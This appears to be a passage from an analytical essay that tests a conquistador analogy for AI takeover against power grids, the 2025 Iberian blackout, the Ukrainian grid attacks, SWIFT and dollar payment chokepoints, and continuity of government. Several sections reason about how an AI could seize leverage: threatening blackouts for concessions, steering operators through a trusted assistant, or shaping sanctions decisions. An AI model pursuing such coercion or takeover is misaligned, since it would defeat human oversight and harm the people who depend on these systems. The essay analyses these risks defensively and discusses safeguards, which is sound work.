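*The Autocratic Legacy of Early Statehood*, a statistical study of non-European countries, supports this way of combining the evidence. Some countries were strong enough to resist colonization. Others were colonized but had enough of a state for the colonizers to rule through, while less developed states were easier to colonize and received more settlers and European institutions. In India, for example, the British ruled through an existing state. In 1765, a year after his side lost a battle to Britain's East India Company, the Mughal emperor granted the company the right to collect taxes in Bengal. The company gained a working tax system because people still recognized the emperor's authority to grant that right.

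*Persistence or Reversal of Fortune?* describes two theories that seem to conflict. One is that the most powerful empires outside Europe became poor and marginal in the world economy. The other is that the most centralized states were the most likely to resist. Both can be partly right, because the first is mainly about empires that lost, while the second also covers states that did not lose.

Premise 1 therefore needs the condition that the attacker can defeat or capture the centre. Centralization may then speed up the conquest, but it also makes the centre harder to defeat or capture. Whether it helps an attacker overall depends on the attacker's strength, and a weak attacker may do better against scattered opponents it can fight one at a time.

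### What else separated the American cases

The two empires differed from the peoples who held out in wealth, terrain and way of life, as well as in their epidemics and dense, tribute-paying populations. Gold and silver drew conquerors to the empires and gave them a reason to stay, while the Itza lived behind miles of forest. The Chichimeca could move away from an army, which a city could not do. Each of these differences could partly explain why the empires fell faster, even if centralization had no effect.

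Disease received the most attention in the debate over Kokotajlo's essay. Matthew Barnett argued that it was the main cause of the conquests and that technology and strategy mattered much less. He wrote that smallpox had wrecked the Aztec chain of command and had killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac and his heir, which set off the civil war that Atahualpa won. He also pointed out that many African societies had technology no better than that of the Incas, but Europeans could not conquer most of them until the late nineteenth century. He attributed this to Africans' immunity to Old World diseases and to malaria, which kept Europeans out until they had quinine.

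Kokotajlo pointed to Albuquerque in his reply, and added that the Spaniards would still have been vastly outnumbered even if an epidemic had cut the strength of the American empires by 90 percent. On his rough figures, the lesson would then be that a small force beat a region 1,000 times its size instead of 10,000 times.

Barnett disputed that a society that loses 90 percent of its people keeps a tenth of its power. He thought it would barely function, and that an Inca expedition could have taken Madrid if 90 percent of Spaniards had died. Kokotajlo doubted that the Incas would have had the technology or experience. Another reader suggested settling the question with a survey of how much power societies kept after losses on that scale, but neither Barnett nor Kokotajlo had one.

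Kokotajlo added a caveat about chaos and disruption, which he later withdrew. Barnett thought the caveat made the conclusion nearly trivial, since few people doubt that an organized group can take over a collapsing society. He also saw no reason to assume advanced AI would appear in such a world, and thought whatever caused the collapse would deserve more attention than the takeover. Kokotajlo answered that civil wars and unrest are common, and that what Cortés and Pizarro needed was local factions willing to join them. He admitted that the exchange had made him less confident.

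The evidence from Peru supports Kokotajlo's view that the empire still worked. In late 1532 it still had large armies, full storehouses and working relay runners. The highest estimates of deaths also cover several epidemics, many of which came after the conquest. But Barnett was right that disease mattered. It may have helped Pizarro most by killing an emperor and his heir, which started a war across the empire. If so, centralization and disease acted together, and comparing Peru with Chile can't show how much each contributed. Disease alone also can't explain why some conquests were quick and others slow, because epidemics struck the Maya and the Mapuche too.

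### How much a handful of cases can show

The two empires fell before the other four American societies in the earlier chronology. Six societies form 15 pairs, so if the order had been random, any particular pair would have had a 1 in 15 chance of falling first. Their falling first is weak evidence that the empires had something in common that made them fall early, and it is weaker still because people noticed the pattern before choosing the cases. It supports the rival explanations exactly as well as it supports centralization.

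Sokoto, the Igbo and the Baule make it more plausible that a conqueror can take over a centralized society quickly, but Ethiopia and Samori Touré's state show that a conqueror can also fail or take a long time. We can't estimate a rate from these cases. That would require a list of attacks that includes the failures, with dates for the first invasion and the end of organized resistance. Ertan and colleagues recorded when each country became a colony, but not how many expeditions failed before that or how long people kept fighting afterwards.

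## Power grids: one connected machine with many operators

Premise 2 of the argument is that modern infrastructure is centralized in the same sense as the empires Spain conquered. A power grid looks like the best example, because almost everything else in a modern country needs electricity, and most of that electricity crosses one network supervised by a national control room. But the control room directly commands only part of the grid. Power stations, substations and automatic devices do much to keep it running, and they respond mainly to local conditions.

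### How a large grid works

European grids carry alternating current at 50 cycles a second (50 hertz). The large generators in coal, gas, nuclear and hydroelectric plants turn in step with this frequency from Portugal to Poland and Turkey, so physically they form one machine. When customers use more power than the plants supply, every generator slows a little and the frequency falls, and when they use less, it rises. Paul Cuffe, an electrical engineer at University College Dublin, told Euronews (2025) that trouble with a generator in Madrid "can immediately be felt in Barcelona or Lisbon".

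No single operator runs the whole grid. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, has 40 members in 36 countries, and each looks after the high-voltage lines in its own territory. Each operator's control room forecasts demand, watches the frequency and the flows on its lines, and tells plants to produce more or less when the forecast turns out wrong. On a normal day, plants offer their output on a market that determines which of them run, and the operator checks that the result is safe for the grid, according to Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish operator.

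Operators prepare for failures by following the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to keep working after it loses any single line, transformer or power station. Suppose three identical lines feed a city, and each can carry 130 megawatts (MW). If the city needs 240 MW, each line carries 80. When one fails, the other two carry 120 each and the city keeps its power. If the city needed 300 MW, the other two would have to carry 150 each, which is more than they can. The rule therefore limits the city to 260 MW, although the three lines together could carry 390. The rule doesn't protect the city if two lines fail at once.

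Protective devices beside each line, transformer and generator measure current, voltage and frequency. If a reading goes out of range, they disconnect the equipment within a fraction of a second, without instructions from the control room. This prevents damage to expensive equipment, but the rest of the grid must then run without it.

Voltage, unlike frequency, differs from place to place, so engineers have to control it locally. They do this mostly by managing reactive power, energy that surges back and forth between the grid and its equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that produces reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. In *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (2026), Bialek, a power engineer at Imperial College London, explains that reactive power cannot travel far without causing large differences in voltage along the way. Each region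 therefore needs its own means of control.

After a total blackout, most power stations cannot restart alone because their pumps, fans and controls need electricity. A few stations, often hydroelectric ones, can start without outside power, which engineers call a black start. Each of these stations then supplies a small area cut off from the rest of the grid, called an island. Operators enlarge the islands and join them once their frequencies match.

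### Cascades and hubs

A cascade begins when the loss of one piece of equipment pushes others beyond their limits. In the example of the city at 300 MW, a storm might knock out the first line, and that loss would make the other two fail. In a real grid, the power spreads over every remaining path, so an overload can appear on a line far from the original fault.

Network theorists offered a simpler way to find the weak points of such systems. *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, a 2000 paper by the physicists Albert, Jeong and Barabási, compared two kinds of network, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one, every node had roughly the same number of links. In the other, called scale-free, most nodes had few links and a small number had very many. The physicists removed nodes and measured the damage by how much the average distance between nodes grew.

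Removing 5 percent of the nodes at random from the scale-free network did not change the distance, because nearly all the lost nodes were minor ones. Removing the 5 percent with the most links doubled it. The more even network was affected about equally in both cases. In a test on a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes, removing 2.5 percent at random did no harm, but removing the best-connected 2.5 percent more than tripled the distance. The Internet has no central owner, so this result suggests that a system can have many independent operators and still depend on a few points.

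Albert and colleagues did not test a power grid, but Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack did in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?* (2010). They used data from 40 areas of the grid that serves the eastern United States, plus a standard test network. They removed up to ten nodes at a time, chosen either at random or by importance, and scored the damage with two measures based only on the network's layout. They also ran a model in which power followed physical laws and overloaded lines disconnected, and counted the customer demand left unserved.

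The layout measures and the physical model agreed on the broad trend but often disagreed about particular failures. Hines and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.48 (a perfect match would give 1) between blackout size and a layout measure of how many generators each node can still reach. Many failures that barely changed this measure caused very large blackouts. They concluded that layout alone "can be misleading" as a guide to a grid's weak points. *Topological Performance Measures as Surrogates for Physical Flow Models* (2013) explains that researchers still use layout models because they need far less data, while the most accurate physical models are often impractical for large systems.

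The physical model did support one part of the claim about hubs, that some substations matter far more than others. Losing ten random nodes blacked out an average of 20 percent of an area's demand, while losing the ten that carried the most power blacked out 72 percent. However, each area in the test was only a small part of the eastern grid.

Even this better model treats voltage as constant, a common simplification, and disconnects lines only when they carry too much current. It therefore leaves out the kind of failure that began the 2025 European blackout, the largest in more than twenty years, when voltage was too high on lines that were carrying too little current.

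### The Iberian blackout of 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, and about 55 million people lost power. A panel of 49 experts investigated and published its final report in March 2026. Damian Cortinas, the president of ENTSO-E, told Euronews (2026) that "there is no single cause". The panel identified technical and organizational causes, and an attack was not among them.

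Wind and solar plants, many of them in the southwest, were producing about 70 percent of Spain's electricity that day. Only ten conventional plants, fewer than usual, were available to adjust the voltage, and few of them were in the southwest. At 12:03 the grid's voltage and power began to swing, which Bialek attributes to the controls of a single renewable plant. At 12:19 a second set of swings began, in which Iberian generators oscillated in opposition to those of eastern Europe.

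Spanish operators calmed the swings by the usual methods. They switched ten lines back on, reduced exports to France and disconnected some of the equipment that absorbs reactive power. These measures also raised the voltage, partly because lightly loaded lines produce more reactive power than they absorb.

ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) traces the collapse almost second by second. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected because of high voltage, which removed 355 MW of generation. Nineteen seconds later another 727 MW disconnected in Badajoz, followed within about a second by 928 MW across five provinces. Each loss raised the voltage further because it left the lines more lightly loaded and removed plants that had been absorbing reactive power. By 12:33:18 Spain had lost about 2,500 MW, roughly a tenth of its demand, and the remaining plants were about to disconnect.

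Spain and Portugal both had an automatic defence that disconnects some customers when the frequency falls. This helps when power is short, but here it raised the voltage further by taking more load off the lines. Bialek reports that blocking the disconnections would not have prevented the blackout. Some equipment that could have lowered the voltage sat idle because Spanish operators had to connect it by hand and ran out of time. In France, about half of such equipment can connect automatically.

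According to Digital Substation, a trade publication that summarized the full report, the grid met the N-1 rule in all the operators' calculations that morning. The rule assumes that one element fails and the rest hold. In Spain, the same rise in voltage hit many plants at once, and some disconnected at voltages they were supposed to withstand. The earlier probability model also fails here because it assumed independent centres.

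Protection systems stopped the collapse at the French border. At 12:33:21 they disconnected the alternating-current lines to France because the Iberian generators had fallen out of step with the rest of Europe. The collapse still spread from Spain to Portugal, although Portugal's renewable plants helped to control voltage and its grid had no earlier problems of its own.

Spain relied on its neighbours as well as its own plants to restart its grid. According to ENTSO-E's preliminary chronology (2025), the first line from France was working again at 12:44 and a connection from Morocco at 13:04. Several Spanish hydroelectric stations had begun black starts by about 13:30. BBC's *How Spain powered back to life from unprecedented national blackout* reports that gas plants also played a significant part, while the four nuclear reactors running at the time of the blackout had shut down automatically.

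The utility company Endesa describes in *Zero power on the grid. Now what?* how islands of supply spread across Spain, although a setback in the south forced engineers to start again from nothing. About half the affected customers had power by ten in the evening. In Portugal, black starts failed at first but succeeded at 16:11 and 17:26, and lines from Spain later sped up the restoration.

### The attacks on Ukraine

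Intruders cut off electricity in Ukraine in December 2015 and again in December 2016. In the first attack, they gained access to the control systems of three regional distribution companies and used those systems to disconnect substations. They also damaged the systems, so staff could not reconnect the substations remotely. Crews drove to the substations and closed the switches by hand, and the companies worked with limited remote control for some time afterwards.

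The second attack used malware against a single transmission substation near Kyiv. Engineers again switched to manual operation and restored supply in about an hour.

The table lists these attacks alongside two unintentional outages. The 2006 entry is based on L'Orient Today's *Electricity largely restored in Spain and Portugal after massive outage*, and the number of Ukrainian customers affected in 2015 comes from a US government team that investigated the attack.

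| Outage | Who lost power | Time to restore | What restored supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe, November 2006, after a failure in the German network | About 10 million people in six countries | Nearly an hour | Operators raised generation and rejoined parts of the grid that had separated |
| Western Ukraine and the Kyiv region, December 2015, attack | About 225,000 customers, mostly households | One to six hours | Crews worked switches by hand |
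| Kyiv, December 2016, attack | About a fifth of the city's demand | About an hour | Engineers switched to manual control |
| Spain and Portugal, April 2025, technical failure | About 55 million people | About 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain | Lines from France and Morocco, black starts at hydroelectric stations, then gas plants |

The accidents affected far more people than the attacks. Larger attacks may still be possible, because the intruders may not have wanted a bigger blackout, and two cases are too few to set a limit. The attacks do show that access to a control system is not enough to keep the power off. Ukraine recovered quickly because staff could work the equipment by hand. A company with fewer crews, or with staff who had never practised this, would probably take longer.

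### Disabling a grid and commanding one

In 2015, the intruders in Ukraine briefly met two of the three conditions that let Spain rule through a captured centre, because they knew how to give valid commands and the switches responded to them. They didn't meet the third, because crews could go to the substations and issue competing commands, so the intruders lost control within hours.

An attacker who wanted to rule through a grid would have to keep it running, which means matching supply to demand every second, replacing plants that break down and repairing lines after storms. People would have to deliver fuel, staff the plants and climb the towers. Manco's labourers built Pizarro a bridge because they accepted Manco as emperor. Repair crews would have no similar reason to work for an intruder, although they might do so under threat or because they didn't know who was giving the orders.

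The attacker would also face the control room's limits, several of which the Iberian blackout exposed. Conventional plants that Red Eléctrica had counted on absorbed less than three quarters of the reactive power it requested, and Spanish rules set no penalty for this. Renewable plants did not adjust their reactive power to the voltage. Local network companies could not see the output of small solar installations in real time. A national control room may have no direct way to command small plants, though attackers can target the plants themselves, as they did with Polish wind and solar farms in 2025.

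The investigators had "significant difficulties" obtaining good data from several Spanish network and generating companies, according to their slides in ESIG's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025). In April 2026 Spain's regulator opened investigations into Red Eléctrica and the big generating companies over possible breaches of the rules.

Seizing a power grid differs from seizing Cuzco because the captor has to keep thousands of people and machines in balance every second. The Inca storehouses could feed Pizarro's men for months after the officials who filled them had gone. Electricity has to be produced almost at the moment people use it, so an attacker who seizes a grid gains very little stored wealth. The attacker gains the power to decide who gets electricity, but only while the system runs.

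### AI in the control room

An AI system might gain that power without breaking in, if operators came to depend on it. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) at Australia's national science agency argue in their survey *SoK* that earlier security planning for infrastructure assumed separate networks and decisions at human speed, and that organizations are adopting AI faster than they are developing ways to check it.

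Thapa and colleagues' main example is hypothetical. A grid operator uses an AI assistant, supplied by an outside company, to sort incidents and support decisions. Someone corrupts the information the assistant relies on, and during an emergency it recommends a dangerous switching action that looks like normal procedure. A tired operator with little time accepts it. The example is meant to show how humans can lose effective control while still formally approving each step. It involves an outside adversary, but the operator would be in much the same position if the assistant had aims that nobody intended.

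This comes closer to commanding a grid than the Ukrainian attacks did. The order arrives in the usual form from a source people already trust, so the crews have no reason to override it. But an assistant that gave dangerous advice would cause a failure, which would lead to an investigation. To command the grid for long, it would have to give good advice almost all the time and use its influence sparingly. Thapa and colleagues offer no evidence that this has happened. They recommend limiting what such systems can do, requiring human approval, and keeping a way to undo the systems' actions.

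Human approval would not have helped in Spain, where the final cascade left less than a minute and a half to act. Faster emergencies push operators towards automation, but automation does not have to give an AI authority over the grid. Some equipment in France connects itself when the voltage rises, and equipment of this kind can follow a fixed rule based on a local measurement.

Micah Steffenson of Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, argues in *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it* that defenders can no longer count on repairing flaws faster than attackers find them. He wrote it after the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. He would redesign the most important functions so that no digital attack could cause their worst failures, without disconnecting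 whole systems. His laboratory developed this method, so he has an interest in promoting it. Ukraine's experience gives it some support, because the intruders who opened switches remotely could not stop crews from closing them by hand.

### What cutting the power would gain and cost

A blackout would give an AI some hours of confusion. Phones, payments and transport fail as batteries run down, and governments find it harder to learn what is happening and organize a response. This would mainly help an attacker that had another way of taking control ready to use. Spain's blackout did not by itself weaken the government's control. L'Orient Today reported that the streets of Madrid were calm and friendly, and the prime minister said that hospitals were working properly. People might have behaved differently if they had believed an enemy caused the outage.

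The threat of a blackout might be more useful to an AI than a blackout. An AI that could cut and restore the power could demand concessions in return for keeping it on. To do that, it would have to keep its access after the first demonstration, when engineers across the country would be looking for it. Each outage would also give operators a reason to move to manual control.

A blackout could seriously harm the AI. It would cut off the AI's own power and stop factories and services that the AI might need. It would also lead people who had only suspected the AI to treat the situation as an emergency. Cortés could destroy Tenochtitlan and still benefit because he had a large army outside the city and allies who could supply it. An AI without a comparable force could do little to exploit the damage.

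In October 2022 Russia began a much longer attempt to cut off Ukraine's power, bombing power stations and substations on a large scale. Ukrainians lived through winters of long outages, but their government stayed in office and their army went on fighting. This is stronger evidence than the cyberattacks provided that disabling a country's grid does not make it obey. But Ukraine could import electricity and replacement equipment from its neighbours, just as Spain could restart from French and Moroccan lines. An AI that disabled many countries' grids at once would remove much of that help, and none of these cases shows how long recovery would take without it.

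## Finance and trade networks: control of hubs as leverage

Governments can put pressure on other countries by controlling hubs of finance and trade, the points in a network that a large share of all transactions or traffic must cross. Several governments have done this for years at a time while the networks kept working for almost everyone else. By contrast, an attacker who cuts off a country's electricity gains little unless it can also keep the grid running. Payment systems may therefore be the closest modern counterpart to the office of Inca emperor, which Pizarro captured in Peru.

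Farrell and Newman (2019) coined the term "weaponized interdependence" for a state's use of its control over network hubs to watch or cut off others. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner 2020) describes the state's gain as "a bargaining advantage". Pizarro gained more than that, because Atahualpa's subjects carried out his orders, whereas a country that loses access to a hub can still refuse to do what the other side wants.

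### Why networks grow hubs

Farrell and Newman argue that global networks tend to become more unequal as they grow, although nobody plans it. Some scholars had expected power to spread out as countries became more connected. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, for example, thought that the United States was only one of several possible hubs and that the differences would shrink as new connections formed.

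Cost is one reason payment networks have hubs. In 2016 about 11,000 financial institutions used SWIFT, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, to send each other payment instructions. Linking every pair with its own secure line would take about 60 million lines, while linking each institution to one exchange takes about 11,000.

Another reason is that newcomers prefer to join where others already are. Suppose one exchange has 50 members and its rival has 10, and newcomers choose in proportion to size. The larger exchange then attracts five newcomers for every one that joins the rival, and the gap keeps growing. Even a challenger with a better system has to persuade many users to move at the same time.

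Banks founded SWIFT to avoid depending on a competitor. In the 1970s the First National City Bank of New York, now Citibank, was building its own messaging system, and other banks didn't want to rely on it. A group of European and American banks founded SWIFT in 1973 as a cooperative, with headquarters near Brussels to avoid choosing between New York and London. It grew until nearly every large bank needed it. In 1997 the European Commission ruled that SWIFT had a monopoly and had to open its membership more widely, which made even more institutions depend on it.

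Some kinds of trade have no hub. In 2019 Farrell and Newman gave oil as an example, because the market had so many buyers and sellers that there was no single point of control.

### Watching and cutting off

States can use a hub in two ways. A state with access to a hub can collect information about anyone who uses it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few observers can see everyone. The state can also bar someone from the hub or penalize them for using it, which they call the chokepoint effect.

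They say either effect requires the state to have legal or physical authority over the hub, and laws and agencies that can use that authority.

SWIFT shows why the agencies matter. In 1992 an international body that fights money laundering asked for access to its records, and SWIFT refused, comparing itself to a telephone company. In an interview with the economist Paul Krugman, *Henry Farrell and Abe Newman on Weaponized Interdependence* (Krugman, 2026), Farrell recalls that the US Treasury used to help SWIFT resist the FBI, because Treasury officials saw it as their job to protect the financial system from the security agencies. After the attacks of September 2001, the Treasury wanted to use the same network and issued subpoenas of its own. SWIFT could hardly refuse, because it kept a copy of its data in Virginia.

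American agencies collected huge amounts of data from internet companies and cables on American soil, but they did not use this control to cut countries off. The US government had few legal means of making the companies do so, and officials thought an open internet was good for American business and for democracy. The European Union also faced limits on using SWIFT. The headquarters were on its territory, but its member states had to agree unanimously on sanctions, and it had no agency like the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control, which enforces American sanctions. Farrell and Newman doubt that the EU would have used SWIFT against Iran without American pressure.

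Damaging a hub doesn't give the same leverage as controlling it. In 2008 a ship's anchor cut two undersea cables off Egypt and shut down much of the internet in the Middle East and South Asia. Nobody could demand anything in return for ending the outage, because the only remedy was to repair the cables.

### How a dollar payment travels

SWIFT carries the instruction to pay, but the money moves through other systems.

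| System | What it does | Who runs it | Who can make it exclude a bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWIFT | Carries payment instructions between banks in more than 200 countries | A cooperative of financial institutions, based in Belgium | The EU by law; the United States by threatening sanctions |
| Fedwire | Moves dollars at once between the accounts that banks hold at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank | The Federal Reserve | The US government |
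| CHIPS (Clearing House Interbank Payments System) | Offsets large dollar payments against each other, so that banks need less cash | A New York company that large banks own | The US government |

When a refinery in India buys $50 million of oil from a seller in Dubai, its bank sends a SWIFT message, but the dollars usually move between two correspondent banks in New York, which hold accounts for the Indian and Emirati banks. The correspondent banks settle through Fedwire or CHIPS, and the difference matters if one of those systems fails. If two banks owe each other $100 million and $90 million, CHIPS can settle both debts with $10 million, while on Fedwire the banks would move the full $190 million.

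The New York banks have to obey American law, so the Treasury can forbid them to handle a payment between two foreigners. It can also threaten to close a foreign bank's New York accounts if the bank does business with a sanctioned country. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay almost $9 billion for moving dollars on behalf of clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba. Other banks then had good reason to drop such clients without waiting for an order.

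### The cut-offs of Iranian and Russian banks

In early 2012 an American campaign group pressed SWIFT to expel Iran's banks, and a US Senate committee approved language that would allow sanctions on SWIFT. In March the EU made it illegal to provide SWIFT's service to Iranian banks under EU sanctions, and SWIFT disconnected as many as 30 of them. Iran turned to barter, gold and middlemen. During the talks that led to the 2015 nuclear agreement, its foreign minister made ending the SWIFT ban a top priority. This is good evidence that the cut-off hurt, but Western governments were also restricting Iran's oil sales at the time, so it is unclear from the talks how much of the pressure came from SWIFT.

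The United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions over the protests of its European allies. SWIFT again disconnected important Iranian banks, saying this would protect the stability of the financial system. An EU law forbade European companies to obey the American sanctions, but many left Iran anyway because they had more to lose in the United States. Britain, France and Germany set up a separate payment channel, which completed one transaction before they closed it in 2023. Although SWIFT was under European jurisdiction, European governments couldn't protect its users from the US Treasury.

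Iran did not give way this time. It kept selling oil, mostly to China, and in 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60 percent, far above the limit in the agreement that the United States had left.

Russia had more time to prepare. When Western politicians discussed cutting it off in 2014, Vladimir Putin said that the Americans were "cutting the branch they are sitting on", and the Russian central bank began to build its own messaging system. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the EU had SWIFT disconnect seven Russian banks. It did not disconnect Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, until June, and it left Gazprombank connected, because European countries were still paying for Russian energy. Western governments also froze about $300 billion of the central bank's reserves.

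Russia's economy shrank by less than 2 percent in 2022 and grew the next year, and its army went on fighting. By 2023 the Chinese yuan had overtaken the dollar in trading on Moscow's main exchange. But Russia's new payment arrangements still depended on banks that the United States could threaten. In December 2023 the US government said it would punish foreign banks that served Russia's war industry, and many Chinese banks then delayed or refused Russian payments, although China had never joined the sanctions.

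Hubs lose some of their value to a government each time it uses them as leverage. In their 2023 book *Underground Empire*, Farrell and Newman argue that each American sanction gives other countries a stronger reason to build alternatives, according to a review in E-International Relations, though they don't predict that American dominance will end soon. The Russian case fits both parts of that argument. Russia found other ways to pay, but they were slower and less reliable, and after eight years of preparation it still needed banks in other countries.

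### China's rare earths and the Strait of Hormuz

China refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets in cars, wind turbines and missiles. In April 2025 it answered new American tariffs with tariffs of its own and began to require export licences for seven of these metals. Carmakers soon ran short. Minval Politika's *Как Китай использует торговую войну Трампа в своих интересах*, a Russian-language summary of an article in Foreign Affairs, says these measures forced the United States to seek a trade truce.

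In *The Weaponized World Economy* (Foreign Affairs, 2025), Farrell and Newman argue that the age of weaponized interdependence truly began with the deal that followed in June, because the United States was now under the kind of pressure it had put on others. In October 2025 China extended its controls to some foreign products containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, then suspended the extension for a year after Donald Trump met Xi Jinping. In *Weaponizing Interdependence*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Setser considers the precedent set by the controls more important than the tariffs that provoked them.

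The same pressure has worked less well against Japan. In November 2025 its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that a Chinese blockade of Taiwan could justify using Japanese forces, and China then restricted rare-earth exports to Japan. Minval Politika reports that Japan has refused to revise the statement, although the restrictions continue and its rare-earth stocks are shrinking.

The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 is harder to explain with any theory that rests on legal authority. Oil has many sellers, but much of it leaves the Persian Gulf through this one strait. Iran effectively closed it during a six-week war with the United States, and Lynch's Washington Post article *China, Iran weaponized the global economy to beat the U.S* (2026) credits the closure with leading to a ceasefire. Fishman, in *איך מנהלים מלחמה כלכלית*, the Hebrew translation of another Foreign Affairs article,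 compares the method to financial sanctions, because Iran used drones and missiles to change what private companies did.

Iran had no legal right to stop the ships. Shipowners stayed away because they expected an attack, and they kept expecting one as long as Iran had weapons within range. Farrell and Newman count physical as well as legal control of a hub. An attacker with no legal authority could therefore gain similar leverage, but only if it could do damage repeatedly and the defenders could not stop it. The intruders in Ukraine's grid lost that ability within hours.

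### What would happen if a payment hub failed

Payment systems have accidental weak points as well as legal ones. In 2020, Fedwire handled more than 700,000 transfers worth over $3 trillion each day. Five banks, out of roughly 6,500 institutions on the network, sent about half of that money, according to the blog Money and Banking.

Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020) simulated the loss of one of those five in *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They used real Fedwire data and assumed that the attacked bank could receive payments for a whole day but could not send any. Money then piles up in that bank, and the banks that expected to receive it run short. Eisenbach and colleagues counted a bank as impaired if its end-of-day reserves were well below their usual level.

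Their 38 percent figure, often cited as a share of the network, is the impaired banks' share of all bank assets, excluding the attacked bank. Only about 6 percent of institutions were impaired, but some of them were very large. The journal version, *Cyber risk and the U.S. financial system* (2022), gives an average of 31 percent, which is the better figure to use.

The 2021 revision of the study also shows weak points beyond the five big banks. If a technology supplier with several large and medium-sized clients failed and took all of them offline, banks with an average of 60 percent of assets would become impaired. On 9 percent of days, the failure of a group of small American banks, each with less than $10 billion in assets, would impair at least one of the largest banks. If CHIPS stopped working, its users would have to send the full amounts through Fedwire, where payments can need several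 times as much cash.

A longer attack would do more damage, with the average shortfall across the system growing from $122 billion on the first day to $1 trillion on the fifth. An attack would also do more damage during a crisis. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2025), in *When It Rains, It Pours*, estimated that an attack in late February or early March 2020, when the pandemic shook the markets, would have had about 50 percent more effect than one later that year.

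These results all come from simulations. Eisenbach and colleagues noted in 2025 that no cyberattack had yet affected the American financial system as a whole. The basic simulation also omits any response by the authorities. A central bank can lend to banks that are short of cash, and the estimated damage from an attack began to fall in the second week of March 2020, as the Federal Reserve supplied banks with large amounts of money. Lending would help less if an attack corrupted the records of who owed what, because nobody would know how much each bank needed.

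### Two attacks and their repair

In February 2016 thieves used fraudulent SWIFT messages to ask the Federal Reserve Bank of New York for $951 million from the account of Bangladesh's central bank. The New York bank carried out five of the 35 requests, worth $101 million. It held back the other $850 million, partly because a sanctions check flagged the word "Jupiter" in the address of a Manila bank branch. The word happened to match the name of a shipping company under American sanctions.

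Sri Lanka received $20 million of the money that left New York, but it was returned after a bank questioned a misspelled name. The remaining $81 million went to the Philippines, where much of it disappeared through casinos. The Philippine authorities returned about $15 million, so the thieves kept about $66 million, or 7 percent of what they had requested. Bangladesh has spent years in court trying to recover the rest.

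The messages were in the accepted form, so for a few hours the thieves could act with the central bank's authority. Once its staff discovered the theft, they sent orders to stop the payments, and other banks had every reason to help. But much of the money was not recovered. Fedwire transfers are final, so getting money back depends on the cooperation of whoever holds it.

The 2023 ransomware attack on a New York subsidiary of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC) stopped a business without giving the attackers control of it. The subsidiary settled US government bond trades for its clients, and the attack in November forced it to disconnect much of its system. Its staff sent the details of pending trades across Manhattan by messenger on a USB stick. The subsidiary temporarily owed another bank $9 billion, and its parent company put in capital to cover the debt. Some clients sent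 their trades elsewhere, and the bond market kept working. The repair was easier because only one firm had failed, and messengers could not have handled the payments of a whole country.

### Whether an AI would be an intruder or an official

An AI that broke into a payment hub could, like the thieves, give valid orders for a while. It might also attack many banks at once, which would make the repair much slower than in New York. But the hub's staff, the courts and the other banks would all be trying to undo what it had done. The AI would also have trouble using the money to buy electricity, equipment or human help, because it would need sellers who could accept the payment, and officials could freeze the accounts once they knew whose they were. As long as people control the hubs, they could use a central payment system to cut off an AI that has to buy what it needs, much as they might by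 controlling the supply of AI chips.

By contrast, when the Treasury orders a bank to stop a payment, the bank obeys, other banks often go further than they have to, and a customer who objects has to persuade a court. An AI can't legally hold office at the Treasury, but it could come to influence how officials use their authority, because sanctions depend on many routine judgments about which companies are fronts and which payments look suspicious.

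In *The Agentic Regulator*, Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025) cite a figure that 63 percent of financial firms have deployed generative AI, and warn that the industry relies on a small number of outside suppliers. They don't claim that AI systems decide whom to sanction. But if officials came to rely on an AI to draft sanctions lists, they would be in a position like Pizarro's at Cajamarca, where he couldn't check what his prisoner's messengers said. Banks would have no reason to question the resulting orders, because a human would have signed them.

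Even then, the AI would have the same leverage states have today, which has often failed to change other governments' behavior. That leverage would be stronger against people inside the country. Russia could find other banks and currencies, but a person whose bank closes their account has few alternatives. In February 2022, after the Canadian government invoked emergency powers, banks froze more than 200 accounts linked to a truckers' protest in Ottawa, and the protest ended within days. Police were clearing the streets at the same time, so the freeze was only part of the reason. Most of the account holders soon got their money back, and in 2024 a federal judge ruled that the government's use of those powers was unreasonable.

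Such complaints are the main protection against an AI that misused this power, because people who lose their accounts notice immediately and want to know who made the decision. The protection weakens if the same AI also handles the appeals. Kurshan and colleagues propose dividing the oversight of financial AI among the firms, their regulators and independent auditors, so that an attacker who took over one set of checks would not control the others. They illustrate the design with a case study of manipulated trading, but no regulator has yet shown that it works across a whole financial system.

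## How states plan to keep governing after losing their leaders

A state's chain of command is probably the modern system that most resembles what Pizarro captured. When the US Treasury orders a bank to stop a payment, the bank obeys because of the office that issued the order, much as the chiefs at Cajamarca obeyed whoever was emperor. Governments have long worried about decapitation, in which an enemy kills or captures their leaders in the hope that everyone below them collapses or submits. Their main defence is continuity of government, the plans for governing after a state loses its leaders or its capital. The United States publishes an unusual amount of this planning, although the most sensitive parts are secret.

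### The line of succession

The line of succession to the American presidency has eighteen people. The vice president comes first, then the Speaker of the House of Representatives, the president pro tempore of the Senate and the heads of the fifteen cabinet departments in a fixed order. Nearly all of them gather in one room for the president's annual State of the Union address, so one eligible cabinet member stays elsewhere.

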